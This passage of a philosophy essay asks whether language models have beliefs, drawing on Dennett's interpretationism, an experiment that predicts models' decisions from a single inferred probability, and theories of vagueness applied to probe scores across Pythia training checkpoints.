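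*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five models of each size that differed only in their seed. The models first grew more alike as they learned how common each word is, then diverged sharply between steps 256 and 2,000 as they began to use context. Larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest finished about as far apart as they started, although their loss fell throughout. The models agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended further apart than before training. Names of people and places are often rare words, so models that differ only in their seed may disagree most where a sentence states a particular fact.

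## Predicting a model's choices from one inferred belief

Two models that differ only in their seed can disagree about many facts, just as two people can. For an interpretationist, both can still have beliefs, as long as each model's own answers and choices fit together well enough for an observer to predict them by treating the model as a rational believer. In September 2026 Smolin and Wilder devised a measure of this fit and applied it to nine models.

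### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its material, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as it was designed to, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This is how we predict that a chess program won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

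Dennett argues that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in great variety, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that there is nothing more to having beliefs than this.

Dennett excludes a lectern, an apparent counterexample, because the intentional stance gives us no new power to predict it. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew it wouldn't move, and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

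Robert Nozick raised a different objection. If Martians could predict everything people do from physics alone, they would not need to attribute beliefs to us, so perhaps we are believers only to less intelligent observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them. An observer who tracked only the movements would not see what these orders have in common.

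Dennett also describes a graded series. A simple thermostat has a state that we might call a belief that the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank. Dennett imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do, so its states become more definitely about heat and this room. Eventually we say it has beliefs about them, but Dennett doesn't identify which addition makes the difference.

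### When a pattern is really there

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared beliefs to a pattern in a noisy picture. The picture's 900 black or white dots form five black bars, and a computer adds random errors. We can always send the picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, or we can describe the bars and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of this kind is shorter than the full list.

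His six pictures have between 1% and 50% noise. If each dot independently has probability n of being wrong, the exceptions take about 900 × [−n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n)] bits to list:

| Noise | Bits needed for the exceptions | Saving over the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 92% |
| 10% | 422 | 53% |
| 25% | 730 | 19% |
| 33% | 823 | 9% |
| 50% | 900 | 0% |

The saving shrinks smoothly, but "shorter than the full list" is a sharp condition. The noise level at which a description stops meeting it also depends on how many bits it takes to describe the bars. If that takes 50 bits, the description stops being shorter than the list at about 36% noise. A shorter description of the bars would move that point closer to 50%.

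Two observers may also prefer different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern with many exceptions, while Brown uses a complicated one with few. Both make money by betting on the next dot, and there may be no reason to call either wrong. How much error to tolerate depends on how serious the mistakes are and how much work the more accurate description takes.

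### The words "sufficiently well"

Smolin and Wilder take their definition from Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On this definition, a system believes and wants certain things if and only if we can predict what it does "sufficiently well" by assuming that it is rational and believes and wants those things. "Sufficiently well" is vague, even though "if and only if" suggests a precise boundary. A hypothesis that predicts 95% of a system's choices may be good enough and one that predicts 51% may not be, but no percentage in between is an obvious cutoff.

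The definition is vague in more than one respect. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, require an explanation in terms of beliefs to be sufficiently simple compared with its rivals, and sufficiently accurate across a sufficiently wide range of circumstances. We could explain an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground, but gravity is at least as simple and predicts more. We could explain why someone bought a coffee by describing their cells, but that would be far more complicated than citing what they wanted and believed, and not much more accurate. These cases are clear, but an explanation of a language model in terms of beliefs could be accurate enough on medical questions and not across a wide enough range of circumstances.

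Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, so accurate prediction isn't enough to show that it has them. We also need a standard of rationality that connects beliefs to actions, since almost any behaviour would make sense given strange enough beliefs and desires. Wilder describes a range from an agent whose response to one situation doesn't help us predict its response to another, to a perfect Bayesian who always maximises expected benefit. People fall somewhere in between.

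### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder gave the models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- *Kidney screening*: the model reads a real patient's age, weight, medical history and other details, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- *Werewolf*: the model reads part of a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether one particular player is.
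- *Forecasting*: the model reads the materials of a social science experiment and judges which of two groups gave the higher average response.

Each case came with sixteen separate questions. Three asked how likely the answer was, once as a number and twice as a choice among five options. The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the model to decide how much risk justified screening, and the other twelve specified it in one of three ways. For example, a model might read that it should screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or that a bet gains four points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise. Anyone who maximises the expected result should say yes to all three versions if the probability is above 20%, and no if it is below.

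### From a hidden number to a choice

Smolin and Wilder assume that one hidden number, z, lies behind all sixteen answers about a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief that, for instance, the patient is sick. If p is the probability that the model says yes to a question, then

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β × log(z ÷ (1 − z)).

Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every patient. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without such restrictions, a single number could encode any set of answers, and a good fit would mean little.

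Suppose that α is 2.77 and β is 2 for the question about screening. In terms of odds, the equation then becomes

odds of saying yes = 16 × (odds that the patient is sick)².

If z is 0.3, the odds of sickness are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Squaring this and multiplying by 16 gives odds of about 2.9, so the model recommends screening with 75% probability. When z is 0.2, the probability is 50%, so 0.2 is the model's decision threshold. β controls how sharply the choice changes around that threshold. The next table keeps the threshold at 0.2 and varies β.

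| β | Says yes when z = 0.1 | Says yes when z = 0.2 | Says yes when z = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 57% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| 6 | 1% | 50% | 96% |

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each model from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments.

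### How well one number predicts

For highly capable models, the concordance index was between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with a general index of capability. The less capable models were still more likely to say yes as z rose, but the relationship was weak, as in the first row of the table above. The strongest models were closer to the last row.

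These scores also deal with the lectern problem. A model that recommended screening for every patient would be perfectly predictable, but it would get no credit because the concordance index uses only pairs of cases in which the model's answers differ.

Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, and neither did replacing the equation with a more flexible curve. In Dennett's terms, Brown's more complicated pattern showed no advantage over Jones's simple one.

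In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder estimated the equation from two of the three ways of specifying the risk and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with the three domains. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate even when both the wording and the domain were new, while those for weaker models became considerably worse. This is good evidence that the equation captures something general about the capable models, because it was not fitted to the new questions.

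The strongest models also reported the hidden number well when asked. Their stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer predictor.

### Three sizes of Gemma 3

Most of the nine models come from different families, so the link with capability could partly reflect differences in design or training. Only Gemma 3 is tested at several known sizes, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Smolin and Wilder plot the scores of all three but draw their conclusion from the trend across the nine models. The three sizes are too few and too far apart to show whether scores rise steadily or suddenly.

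They do report exact figures by size for a simpler measure, the share of cases in which a model answered all sixteen questions in a usable form. All three Gemma models did this for every patient and every experiment. In Werewolf, the share was 81.4% for the 4B model, 98.8% for 12B and 100% for 27B. This is another all-or-nothing score, so the large increase from 4B to 12B could come from a small improvement per answer. If the sixteen answers were independent, a rise from 98.7% to 99.9% in the rate of usable answers would be enough to produce it.

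Smolin and Wilder discarded every case with an unusable answer, which removed 37% of the Werewolf games for Llama 3.1 70B. If a model tends to break the required format when it is confused, the remaining cases will make it look more coherent than it is, and the true gap between weak and strong models may be wider than the scores show.

### The same odds in different words

Models also differed in their decision thresholds. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have a threshold of 0.2 whether the question specified a 20% probability, a cost ratio of four to one or a bet at four to one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest. The thresholds of weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, depended on the wording, and models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form.

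Such a model can still be predictable. Suppose it recommends screening when z is above 0.2 but accepts the equivalent bet only when z is above 0.4. Its two answers will conflict for patients whose z is between 0.2 and 0.4, but we can predict both answers from z if we know the two thresholds. The conflict is not necessarily irrational, since someone who dislikes risk may also turn down a bet that favours them on average.

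Smolin and Wilder conclude that even less capable models can be usefully described as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that early language models are "not necessarily productively viewed as having beliefs". The two remarks can be reconciled, but they are in tension, as we would expect if weaker models are borderline cases of "sufficiently well". Smolin and Wilder set no minimum score. They also didn't put the sixteen questions to people, whose scores would at least show how coherent an undisputed believer is.

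### How strongly, and whether at all

Two easily confused quantities in this experiment come in degrees. The hidden number z measures how strongly a model believes something about one case, while the quality of the fit measures how well the language of belief suits the model in general. A capable model with a z of 0.5 for some patient is undecided about that patient rather than half a believer, and its choices may follow very predictably from its indecision. The best estimate of z for a weak model may be 0.95 even though its decisions are so erratic that it is doubtful whether it has any view of the patient.

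Keefe's sorites series lowers one person's confidence in a proposition step by step, which changes z while the fit stays high. A series of models varies the fit instead. The question is then how good the fit must be, if any fit is good enough, for it to be correct to call z a degree of belief.

The hidden number can also change within a single model. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Predictions were usually better when the evidence for z came from the same reasoning as the choices, though evidence from different reasoning still helped.

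The low scores of weak models are hard to interpret because, in the main experiment, a model reasoned from scratch before each of its sixteen answers. A model that formed a new opinion each time and acted on it sensibly would get a low score, and so would a model with no opinions at all. An interpretationist might say the first had sixteen short-lived beliefs and the second had none.

### Does prediction amount to belief?

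Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. For example, suppose a simple calculator turns a patient's details into a probability of kidney disease and compares it with a threshold the user enters. That one probability would predict the calculator's answers perfectly, so it would outscore every language model in the kidney test, but few people would say that it has beliefs about patients.

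The interpretationist can answer that the calculator does only one job, like the simple thermostat. Dennett asks for success across a great variety of behaviour, and the calculator can't judge a game of Werewolf. This is a good reply, but if the calculator's perfect score isn't enough for belief, a high score isn't enough for a language model either. Much then depends on how much of the model's other behaviour the same approach can predict. Smolin and Wilder tested three domains, all with single decisions about one unknown fact. They suggest testing other kinds of task, which would show whether the success extends to, say, a long project in which early choices affect later ones.

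Some sceptics object to the word "belief" regardless of the scores. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a dialogue about research of this kind, an audience member doubts that language models have beliefs as people do. The speaker replies that human beliefs may also be unstable and depend on how researchers ask about them. When the audience protests that people can believe things but models are "just patterns of activation", the speaker retreats to calling the beliefs "subjective distributions". Dennett's answer to Nozick would have been a more direct reply. A complete account of a model's activations would not rule out a pattern of belief, just as a complete account of a stockbroker's movements would not.

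Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that choices are the right evidence. They point out that paying a person for correct bets gives them a reason to reveal what they think, whereas a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They therefore prefer to look for beliefs in a model's internal states. Smolin and Wilder avoid part of this problem by asking whether the model would recommend accepting a bet, which doesn't require it to want the winnings. They then check whether its recommendations fit the same probability as its other answers. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* disagrees with Herrmann and Levinstein, arguing that the search for beliefs inside models is too fragile and that we should attribute beliefs based on behaviour.

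A more serious gap is that the scores don't measure whether a model responds correctly to its evidence. Smolin and Wilder infer z from the model's answers and not from the patient's details, so a model convinced that smokers never get kidney disease could score perfectly by always acting on that conviction. The scores therefore can't be used to rebut Zhang and Stoljar, who argue in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* that thinkers are rational by nature and that ChatGPT is not a thinker because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. Dennett's strategy starts from the beliefs a system ought to have, given what it has encountered, so an interpretationist who follows him needs evidence about how models respond to new information as well as about how their choices fit together.

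Even both kinds of evidence together would not persuade everyone. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism about Belief* argues that what someone believes depends on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, and not on the deep architecture of the mind. Someone who accepts this and thinks that experience is essential could grant that a model behaves exactly like a believer and still deny that it is one. Lederman and Mahowald explain that interpretationism does not require experience. An interpretationist can add that we attribute beliefs to other people every day by watching what they do, without first establishing what their experience is like. The sceptic will reply that we take their experience for granted because they are human, and better prediction scores would not settle that disagreement.

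## What a smooth rise implies for vagueness

Most of the capacities that researchers have measured rise gradually, at least as far as the spacing of the models lets us see, and the interpretationist's phrase "sufficiently well" does not specify a point along that rise. But the smooth growth of the capacities behind belief does not entail that belief is vague. Weight also varies smoothly, yet "heavier than one kilogram" has a sharp boundary.

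### Gradual quantities and sharp words

Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, contrasts "heavy", which is vague, with "weighs over 20 kilograms", which is not. Both describe weight, but only the second gives a number. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, similarly analyses "tall" as "having a height above t", where speakers leave t open. "Taller than 173 cm" specifies t. We can also make a precise phrase vague by adding a word. Van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness and linguistics*, points out that "2 o'clock" is not vague but "about 2 o'clock" is, though time passes just as smoothly in both cases.

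Vagueness doesn't require a smooth quantity. The number of siblings a person has is always a whole number, but we may know exactly how many Mary has and still be unsure whether she has "many".

The gradual rise of a capacity therefore gives us a sorites series. Whether "believes" is vague over that series depends on what fixes the word's use. J. Robert G. Williams (2011), reviewing Smith's book in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, explains Smith's definition of vagueness: if two things are very similar in the respects that matter to a vague word, then the claims that the word applies to each are very similar in respect of truth. "Scores at least 0.7 on this probe" fails that condition, since it is simply false of a model that scores 0.699 and simply true of one that scores 0.701. "Believes" meets the condition only if the truth of "this model believes something" changes as gradually as the score does,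 and no probe measures whether it changes that way.

Philosophers have four main theories of what happens between the clear cases. To compare them, we can use the AUC that Ravfogel and colleagues reported for fifteen checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B as a stand-in for whatever belief requires. The AUC measures how well a probe distinguishes true contexts from false ones. This is a large simplification, but it lets us apply each theory to the same numbers.

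### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists, most prominently Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries and that vagueness is our ignorance of where they lie. On this view, a model comes to believe a given proposition at an exact score, say 0.7134, and Pythia-6.9B first crossed that score in a single training step. The view implies that the tolerance premise is false and that every checkpoint either believes the proposition or doesn't.

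Williamson also explains why we can't find the line. Suppose someone calls a model with a score of 0.714 a believer and happens to be right. They would have said the same of a model at 0.713, and been wrong. So they were right by luck, which isn't knowledge. We can know whether a model is a believer only if its score is far enough from the line. Measuring the score more accurately wouldn't help, because we know the score but not where the line is.

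But what could have put the line at 0.7134? Nature may help to fix the boundary of "gold", but probably not that of "thin". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson answers that the boundary depends on all of speakers' dispositions to use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Critics reply that speakers hesitate over borderline cases. If speakers are as reluctant to say that a model believes something as to say that it doesn't, their use of "believes" favours neither answer.

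Williamson responds that truth and falsity are not on a par, because a statement is false whenever nothing makes it true. A tie would therefore make "it believes something" false and put the line at the upper end of the disputed region. But this result seems to depend on the choice of word. If "belief-free" were a common adjective, a tie would make "it is belief-free" false, and the same model would believe something. Williamson therefore needs a reason to treat "believes" as the basic word.

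The idea that usage fixes where a word applies is also harder to apply to checkpoints than to heaps. People learned to use "believes" by talking about people and animals, and hardly anyone has applied it to a half-trained network. If habits of speech fix a line for such cases, the line could move as people get used to talking about models, even if the models stayed the same.

### Every line between 0.6 and 0.8

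Supervaluationists hold that we could make a vague word precise in many ways, all compatible with how we use it, and that our use does not pick out one line. They call each of these ways an admissible precisification. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

Suppose the admissible cutoffs for "believes" are all the AUC scores from 0.6 to 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.65, for example, a checkpoint counts as a believer if its AUC is at least 0.65.

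| Step | AUC | Share of lines it passes | Share of lines on which it is the first to pass | Does it believe anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3,000 | 0.383 to 0.587 | 0% | 0% | no |
| 5,000 | 0.648 | 24% | 24% | borderline |
| 10,000 | 0.667 | 33.5% | 9.5% | borderline |
| 20,000 | 0.754 | 77% | 43.5% | borderline |
| 40,000 | 0.759 | 79.5% | 2.5% | borderline |
| 60,000 | 0.802 | 100% | 20.5% | yes |
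| 80,000 | 0.799 | 99.5% | 0% | borderline |
| 100,000 to 120,000 | 0.818 to 0.835 | 100% | 0% | yes |
| 130,000 | 0.783 | 91.5% | 0% | borderline |
| 143,000 | 0.831 | 100% | 0% | yes |

One premise of the sorites argument is that if the model at step 10,000 believes nothing, then the model at step 20,000 believes nothing. This is false on the lines between 0.667 and 0.754 and true on the others, so overall it is neither true nor false. None of the premises linking neighbouring rows is false on every line, which may be why no single one looks wrong. But some of them are not true, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

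The general tolerance premise, by contrast, is false. Every line has a first checkpoint that passes it, so "some checkpoint is the first to believe something" is true on every line. Critics object that this is the sharp boundary the theory was supposed to avoid. Supervaluationists answer that a sharp boundary would require one particular checkpoint to come first on every line, and the fourth column shows that none does. Similarly, someone can promise to lend you one of their three umbrellas without promising you any particular one. This makes the position intelligible, but it remains odd. Keefe defends the theory despite the oddity, on the ground that it does better overall than its rivals.

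The table also shows a model entering the clear region and leaving it again. The checkpoint at step 60,000 is above every line, but the one at step 80,000 falls below the strictest. The model is clearly a believer from step 100,000 to step 120,000, borderline at 130,000 and clearly a believer again at the end. With the line at exactly 0.8, it gains belief three times and loses it twice. Sorting the checkpoints by AUC would remove these reversals from the series, but the model still went through them during training.

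Some of this movement is probably noise in the AUC figures. We could test more prompts to find out whether the checkpoint at step 80,000 really falls short of 0.8, but no amount of testing could settle whether 0.75 is enough for belief. Only the second uncertainty is about vagueness.

### Why 0.6, and why 0.8?

Nothing in our use of "believes" makes 0.6 the most lenient admissible line or 0.8 the strictest. Moving each limit by 0.02 changes several verdicts:

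| Admissible lines | Clearly believes nothing | Borderline | Clearly believes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 to 0.78 | up to 3,000 | 5,000 to 40,000 | 60,000 onwards |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | up to 3,000 | 5,000 to 40,000; 80,000; 130,000 | 60,000; 100,000 to 120,000; 143,000 |
| 0.58 to 0.82 | up to 1,000 | 3,000 to 100,000; 130,000 | 110,000 and 120,000; 143,000 |

With the narrower range, the model stays in the clear region once it enters, but with the wider range it doesn't reach that region until step 110,000.

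"Clearly believes" and "borderline" have borderline cases of their own, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. We can build a new sorites argument for "clearly believes". If a model with some score clearly believes something, then surely a model whose score is 0.00001 lower does too. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that the untrained network clearly believes it. Anyone who objects to one sharp line between believers and non-believers should also object to two, one on each side of the borderline cases, and to the further lines that more categories would add.

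One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Michael Tye, is to state the theory itself in vague language. The figures 0.6 and 0.8 would then roughly mark where the borderline cases begin and end, and there would be no exact boundaries for them to approximate.

Another response is to let admissibility come in degrees. *Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto 2025) gives each precisification a weight according to how well it fits the meaning of the word. A statement's degree of truth is the total weight of the precisifications on which it is true. The third column of the long table is a special case, in which all lines from 0.6 to 0.8 have equal weight and other lines have none.

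The weights can also tail off gradually instead of stopping abruptly at 0.6 and 0.8. For "tall", Égré draws the threshold from a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If we do the same for belief, with a curve centred on 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the checkpoint at step 3,000 passes thresholds carrying 1% of the weight. The figure rises to 86% at step 20,000, 98% at step 60,000 and 99.6% at the last checkpoint.

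Lassiter, in *Vagueness, Interpretation, and Probabilistic Belief*, uses weights of this kind to explain what is right about tolerance. The weights are a listener's probabilities for the different precise languages a speaker might be using. The listener can accept without paradox that the probability of counting as tall never jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbours, because that probability can still rise from 0 to 1 over the whole series.

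Someone still has to choose the centre and spread of the curve, and our use of "believes" doesn't determine them any more exactly than it determined the lines at 0.6 and 0.8. But the exact choice matters less, because a small shift in the curve changes each percentage only slightly, whereas lowering the strictest line from 0.80 to 0.78 turned the model at step 130,000 from a borderline case into a clear one.

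### Degrees of truth and the choice of scale

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, so "the model at step 20,000 believes something" might be 77% true. They can say that each step in a sorites argument is almost completely true and that the small shortfalls add up. Iacona and Iaquinto compare this to a lottery with 1,000 tickets. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, but we can't conclude that they will all lose.

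They adopt a rule from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, on which the conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of full truth by at most the sum of its premises' shortfalls. We can check this against the fourth column of the long table. The premise that leads from step 3,000 to step 5,000 falls short by 24 percentage points, because it is false on 24% of the lines. The next four fall short by 9.5, 43.5, 2.5 and 20.5 points. The total is 100, exactly enough for "this model believes nothing" to go from completely true at step 3,000 to completely false at step 60,000. If each premise covered a single training step, the shortfalls would be tiny. With a steady climb in AUC between steps 10,000 and 20,000, each premise in that stretch would fall short by less than 0.005 points.

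Many degree theories calculate the truth of "A and B" as the lower of the two degrees, which creates a well-known problem. As someone drifts off to sleep, there is a moment when "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are both half true. "He is awake and he is asleep" is then half true as well, although nobody can be both. Similarly, for Pythia, "the model at step 10,000 believes something and the model at step 20,000 believes nothing" would be 23% true, even though the later model passes every line that the earlier one does. The weighted version of supervaluationism avoids this problem. The whole sentence is not true on any line, so its degree of truth is zero.

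For anyone who hopes to measure degrees of truth by experiment, a more important objection is that the results don't determine which scale to use. AUC can't itself be the degree, because guessing scores 0.5 and a model that guesses doesn't half-believe anything. We could use 2 × AUC − 1 instead, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. But its square and square root also run from 0 to 1 and put the checkpoints in the same order.

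| Step | AUC | 2 × AUC − 1 | Its square | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.648 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 20,000 | 0.754 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 143,000 | 0.831 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The claim that the finished model believes something is more true than false on the first of these scales but not on the second, though the model and the measurements are the same. The experiment gives us no reason to prefer either scale. Temperature scales raise a similar problem, since 20 °C looks like twice 10 °C until we convert both to Fahrenheit and get 68 and 50. We can therefore use a probe score to judge which of two checkpoints is closer to belief by this measure, but the score is not yet a degree of truth.

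Counting lines only partly answers the objection. If we stretch the scale and move the lines with it, each checkpoint still passes the same lines, so the verdicts "yes", "no" and "borderline" don't change. The percentages stay the same only if each line also keeps its weight. If we draw new, equally spaced lines on the squared scale, the checkpoint at step 20,000 passes 68% of them, down from 77%, and the one at step 5,000 passes 15%, down from 24%.

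Smith can reply that, on this version of the degree theory, a vague statement need not have a unique meaning. Several assignments of degrees can be equally acceptable, and we may assert whatever holds on all of them. This is reasonable, but for Pythia it leaves us with little more than the order of the checkpoints, which we already had from the AUC column. Sometimes there isn't even an order. If two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, there may be no answer as to which is redder. There may likewise be no answer as to which is closer to believing among the Qwen3 models that ranked in opposite orders on rewording and implication.

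### A line that moves with the purpose of the talk

Contextualists hold that the boundary of a vague word shifts with the conversation. Égré notes that the threshold for a machine-learning classifier depends partly on the harms and benefits of its decisions, and the threshold for belief may too. A researcher looking for the earliest trace of belief might draw the line at 0.6 and date belief to step 5,000. An engineer who wants to use the model's internal truth signal to catch errors might require 0.8 and date belief to step 60,000. On the contextualist view, both can be right because they use the word "belief" slightly differently.

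Contextualists can also explain why the tolerance premise seems true. *Shifting Sands* (Graff 2000) proposes that the boundary of a vague word depends on the speaker's interests. If you are choosing a cherry tree for the garden and comparing two of almost the same height, distinguishing them isn't worth the effort, so you treat both as tall or neither as tall, and the boundary is never between the two you are comparing. Diana Raffman describes a similar shift in people who work through a series one case at a time. Someone who first attributes belief to a model at step 20,000 may at that moment also become inclined to attribute it to the previous checkpoint, which they had just rejected. So they never apply the word to one neighbour while withholding it from the other.

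Jason Stanley objected that we can put the whole argument into one sentence: if that's a heap, then so is that, and if that is, then so is that, and so on. A word like "now" keeps the same reference throughout such a sentence, so the context can't change partway through. Raffman answers that vague words don't behave like "now". We can say "that elephant is big, and so is that flea", and the standard for "big" changes halfway through.

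That deals with Stanley's sentence, but not with the more basic problem that, even for the engineer's fixed purpose, there is no exact score at which the signal becomes good enough to catch errors. Raffman came to accept that vagueness is different from dependence on context. In a later theory, a vague word has several permissible stopping places even within a single context. As we go down in age among ballerinas in 2024, one competent speaker may stop saying "old" at 33 and another at 32, and neither is mistaken. Applied to Pythia, this would let one person date the start of belief to step 5,000 and another to step 20,000 for the same purpose. Each person recognizes a first believer, so the tolerance premise is false for both, and the paradox arises only if someone changes stopping places partway through the argument.

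### Neither believing nor failing to believe

It may sometimes be a mistake to insist on a yes or no answer about whether a belief is present. *In-Between Believing* (Schwitzgebel 2001) argues that people are often in a state where it is not quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they don't. The fuller account in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2000) includes the case of Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend, she sincerely denies that he does. When he comes home late at night with bloodshot eyes, she feels suspicious and sees through his excuses. In one mood she would admit to her therapist that he smokes, but she would sincerely take it back in another.

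In some situations Geraldine is quite sure that her son smokes, and in others she is quite sure that he doesn't, which is different from being 60% confident that he does. Schwitzgebel thinks that we could know everything about her and still be unable to classify her as a believer or a nonbeliever. His account therefore differs from epistemicism, on which we would be missing a fact about her.

Geraldine may have two stored beliefs, and which one guides her may depend on her mood. Schwitzgebel asks what, on this view, she believes while she is absorbed in a client's account and not thinking about her son. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply to the argument from in-between cases and hold that representations explain the psychological evidence better. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also reject Schwitzgebel's account. Schwitzgebel argues partly that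 a representation seems to be either present or absent, while belief has in-between cases. Pythia's truth signal suggests that representations in networks may not be all-or-nothing, since something like a representation can grow stronger over thousands of training steps.

We would need more than its AUC to judge the checkpoint at step 20,000 an in-between case of belief. The model completed about two thirds of the factual statements correctly, but two very different models could have that average. One would have a firm belief about the capital of France and none about the capital of Burkina Faso, with few in-between beliefs. The other would waver over every fact, as Geraldine does about her son. We could distinguish the two only by asking about single facts repeatedly.

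In early 2025, Schwitzgebel found that chatbots gave stable answers about widely known facts, such as the capital of France, but wavered on some other questions. Asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, then counted along the row and changed its answer to cobalt. Schwitzgebel doubts that any sharp line will separate belief from wavering, and recommends attributing a belief when doing so is good enough for the purposes at hand.

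On Schwitzgebel's account, conscious experience is part of belief, so a system with no experience could be an in-between case at best. If Pythia-6.9B has no experience, then passing every threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, or even scoring a perfect 1, would not make it a clear believer. Schwitzgebel suggests the word "belief*" for the part of belief that doesn't involve experience, and predicts that people will find the asterisk hard to pronounce and gradually drop it. "Belief" would then have changed its meaning, and a model with the right behaviour could go from an in-between case to a clear one without further training.

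## What a sudden jump implies for vagueness

If people drop the asterisk from "belief*", they will move the boundary of "belief" just by talking differently. A sudden jump in the models' abilities might supply a boundary that doesn't depend on how people talk. Some simple skills, such as repeating a sequence, appear abruptly. If the capacities behind belief also appeared abruptly, someone could argue that "believes" was always precise and that experimenters had found its boundary.

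### Words that take their boundaries from nature

Long before anyone knew about atoms, people identified gold by its colour, weight and softness. On Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's account, the word "gold" already referred to the element whose atoms have 79 protons. Pyrite is not gold, even though people often mistake it for gold, and neither is platinum, whose atoms have 78 protons. The boundary is sharp, even though nobody chose it, because an atom can only have a whole number of protons.

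*Many Many Problems* (Weatherson 2003) explains vagueness using an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. How we use a word never fully settles what it refers to. But some properties are more natural than others, meaning roughly that they mark real similarities and differences between things, and a word refers to the most natural property that fits our use of it. This more or less settles what "water" refers to. "Tall woman" could mean a woman over 1,680 mm or over 1,681 mm, and neither property is more natural, so the phrase is vague.

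Applied to belief, the argument runs:

1. Our use of "believes" fits many different boundaries in a series of models.
2. When use leaves several candidates open, a word refers to the most natural of them.
3. A sudden jump in the capacities behind belief would make one candidate far more natural than the rest.
4. So if there is such a jump, "believes" has a sharp boundary there.

An epistemicist could welcome this argument as an explanation of what fixes the hidden line. A supervaluationist could say that the jump leaves only one admissible precisification.

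Premise 2 is controversial. Schwarz describes the theory behind it as a search for the interpretation that best balances the truth of the sentences speakers accept against the naturalness of what their words refer to. He finds the theory unattractive and doubts that Lewis held it. The account of "gold" and "water" is also disputed. Raatikainen's *Natural Kind Terms Again* reports Häggqvist and Wikforss's argument that the account depends on each natural kind having a microscopic essence, which many philosophers of science deny. Raatikainen replies that the account is in less trouble than its critics suggest. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, Kripke thought of natural kinds as real, exclusive divisions there for us to discover, but Putnam did not.

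The argument about belief can survive this objection because it requires only that one boundary be much more natural than its rivals, not that belief have an essence. A small advantage in naturalness would not be enough to override our sense that a word is vague, as one of Weatherson's own examples suggests. Being in the top quarter by height is a more natural property than being over 1,681 mm, so "tall" might mean being in the top quarter, and the word would be less vague than we thought. But it is hard to believe that a woman just below the top quarter is definitely not tall.

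### Steep curves and real breaks

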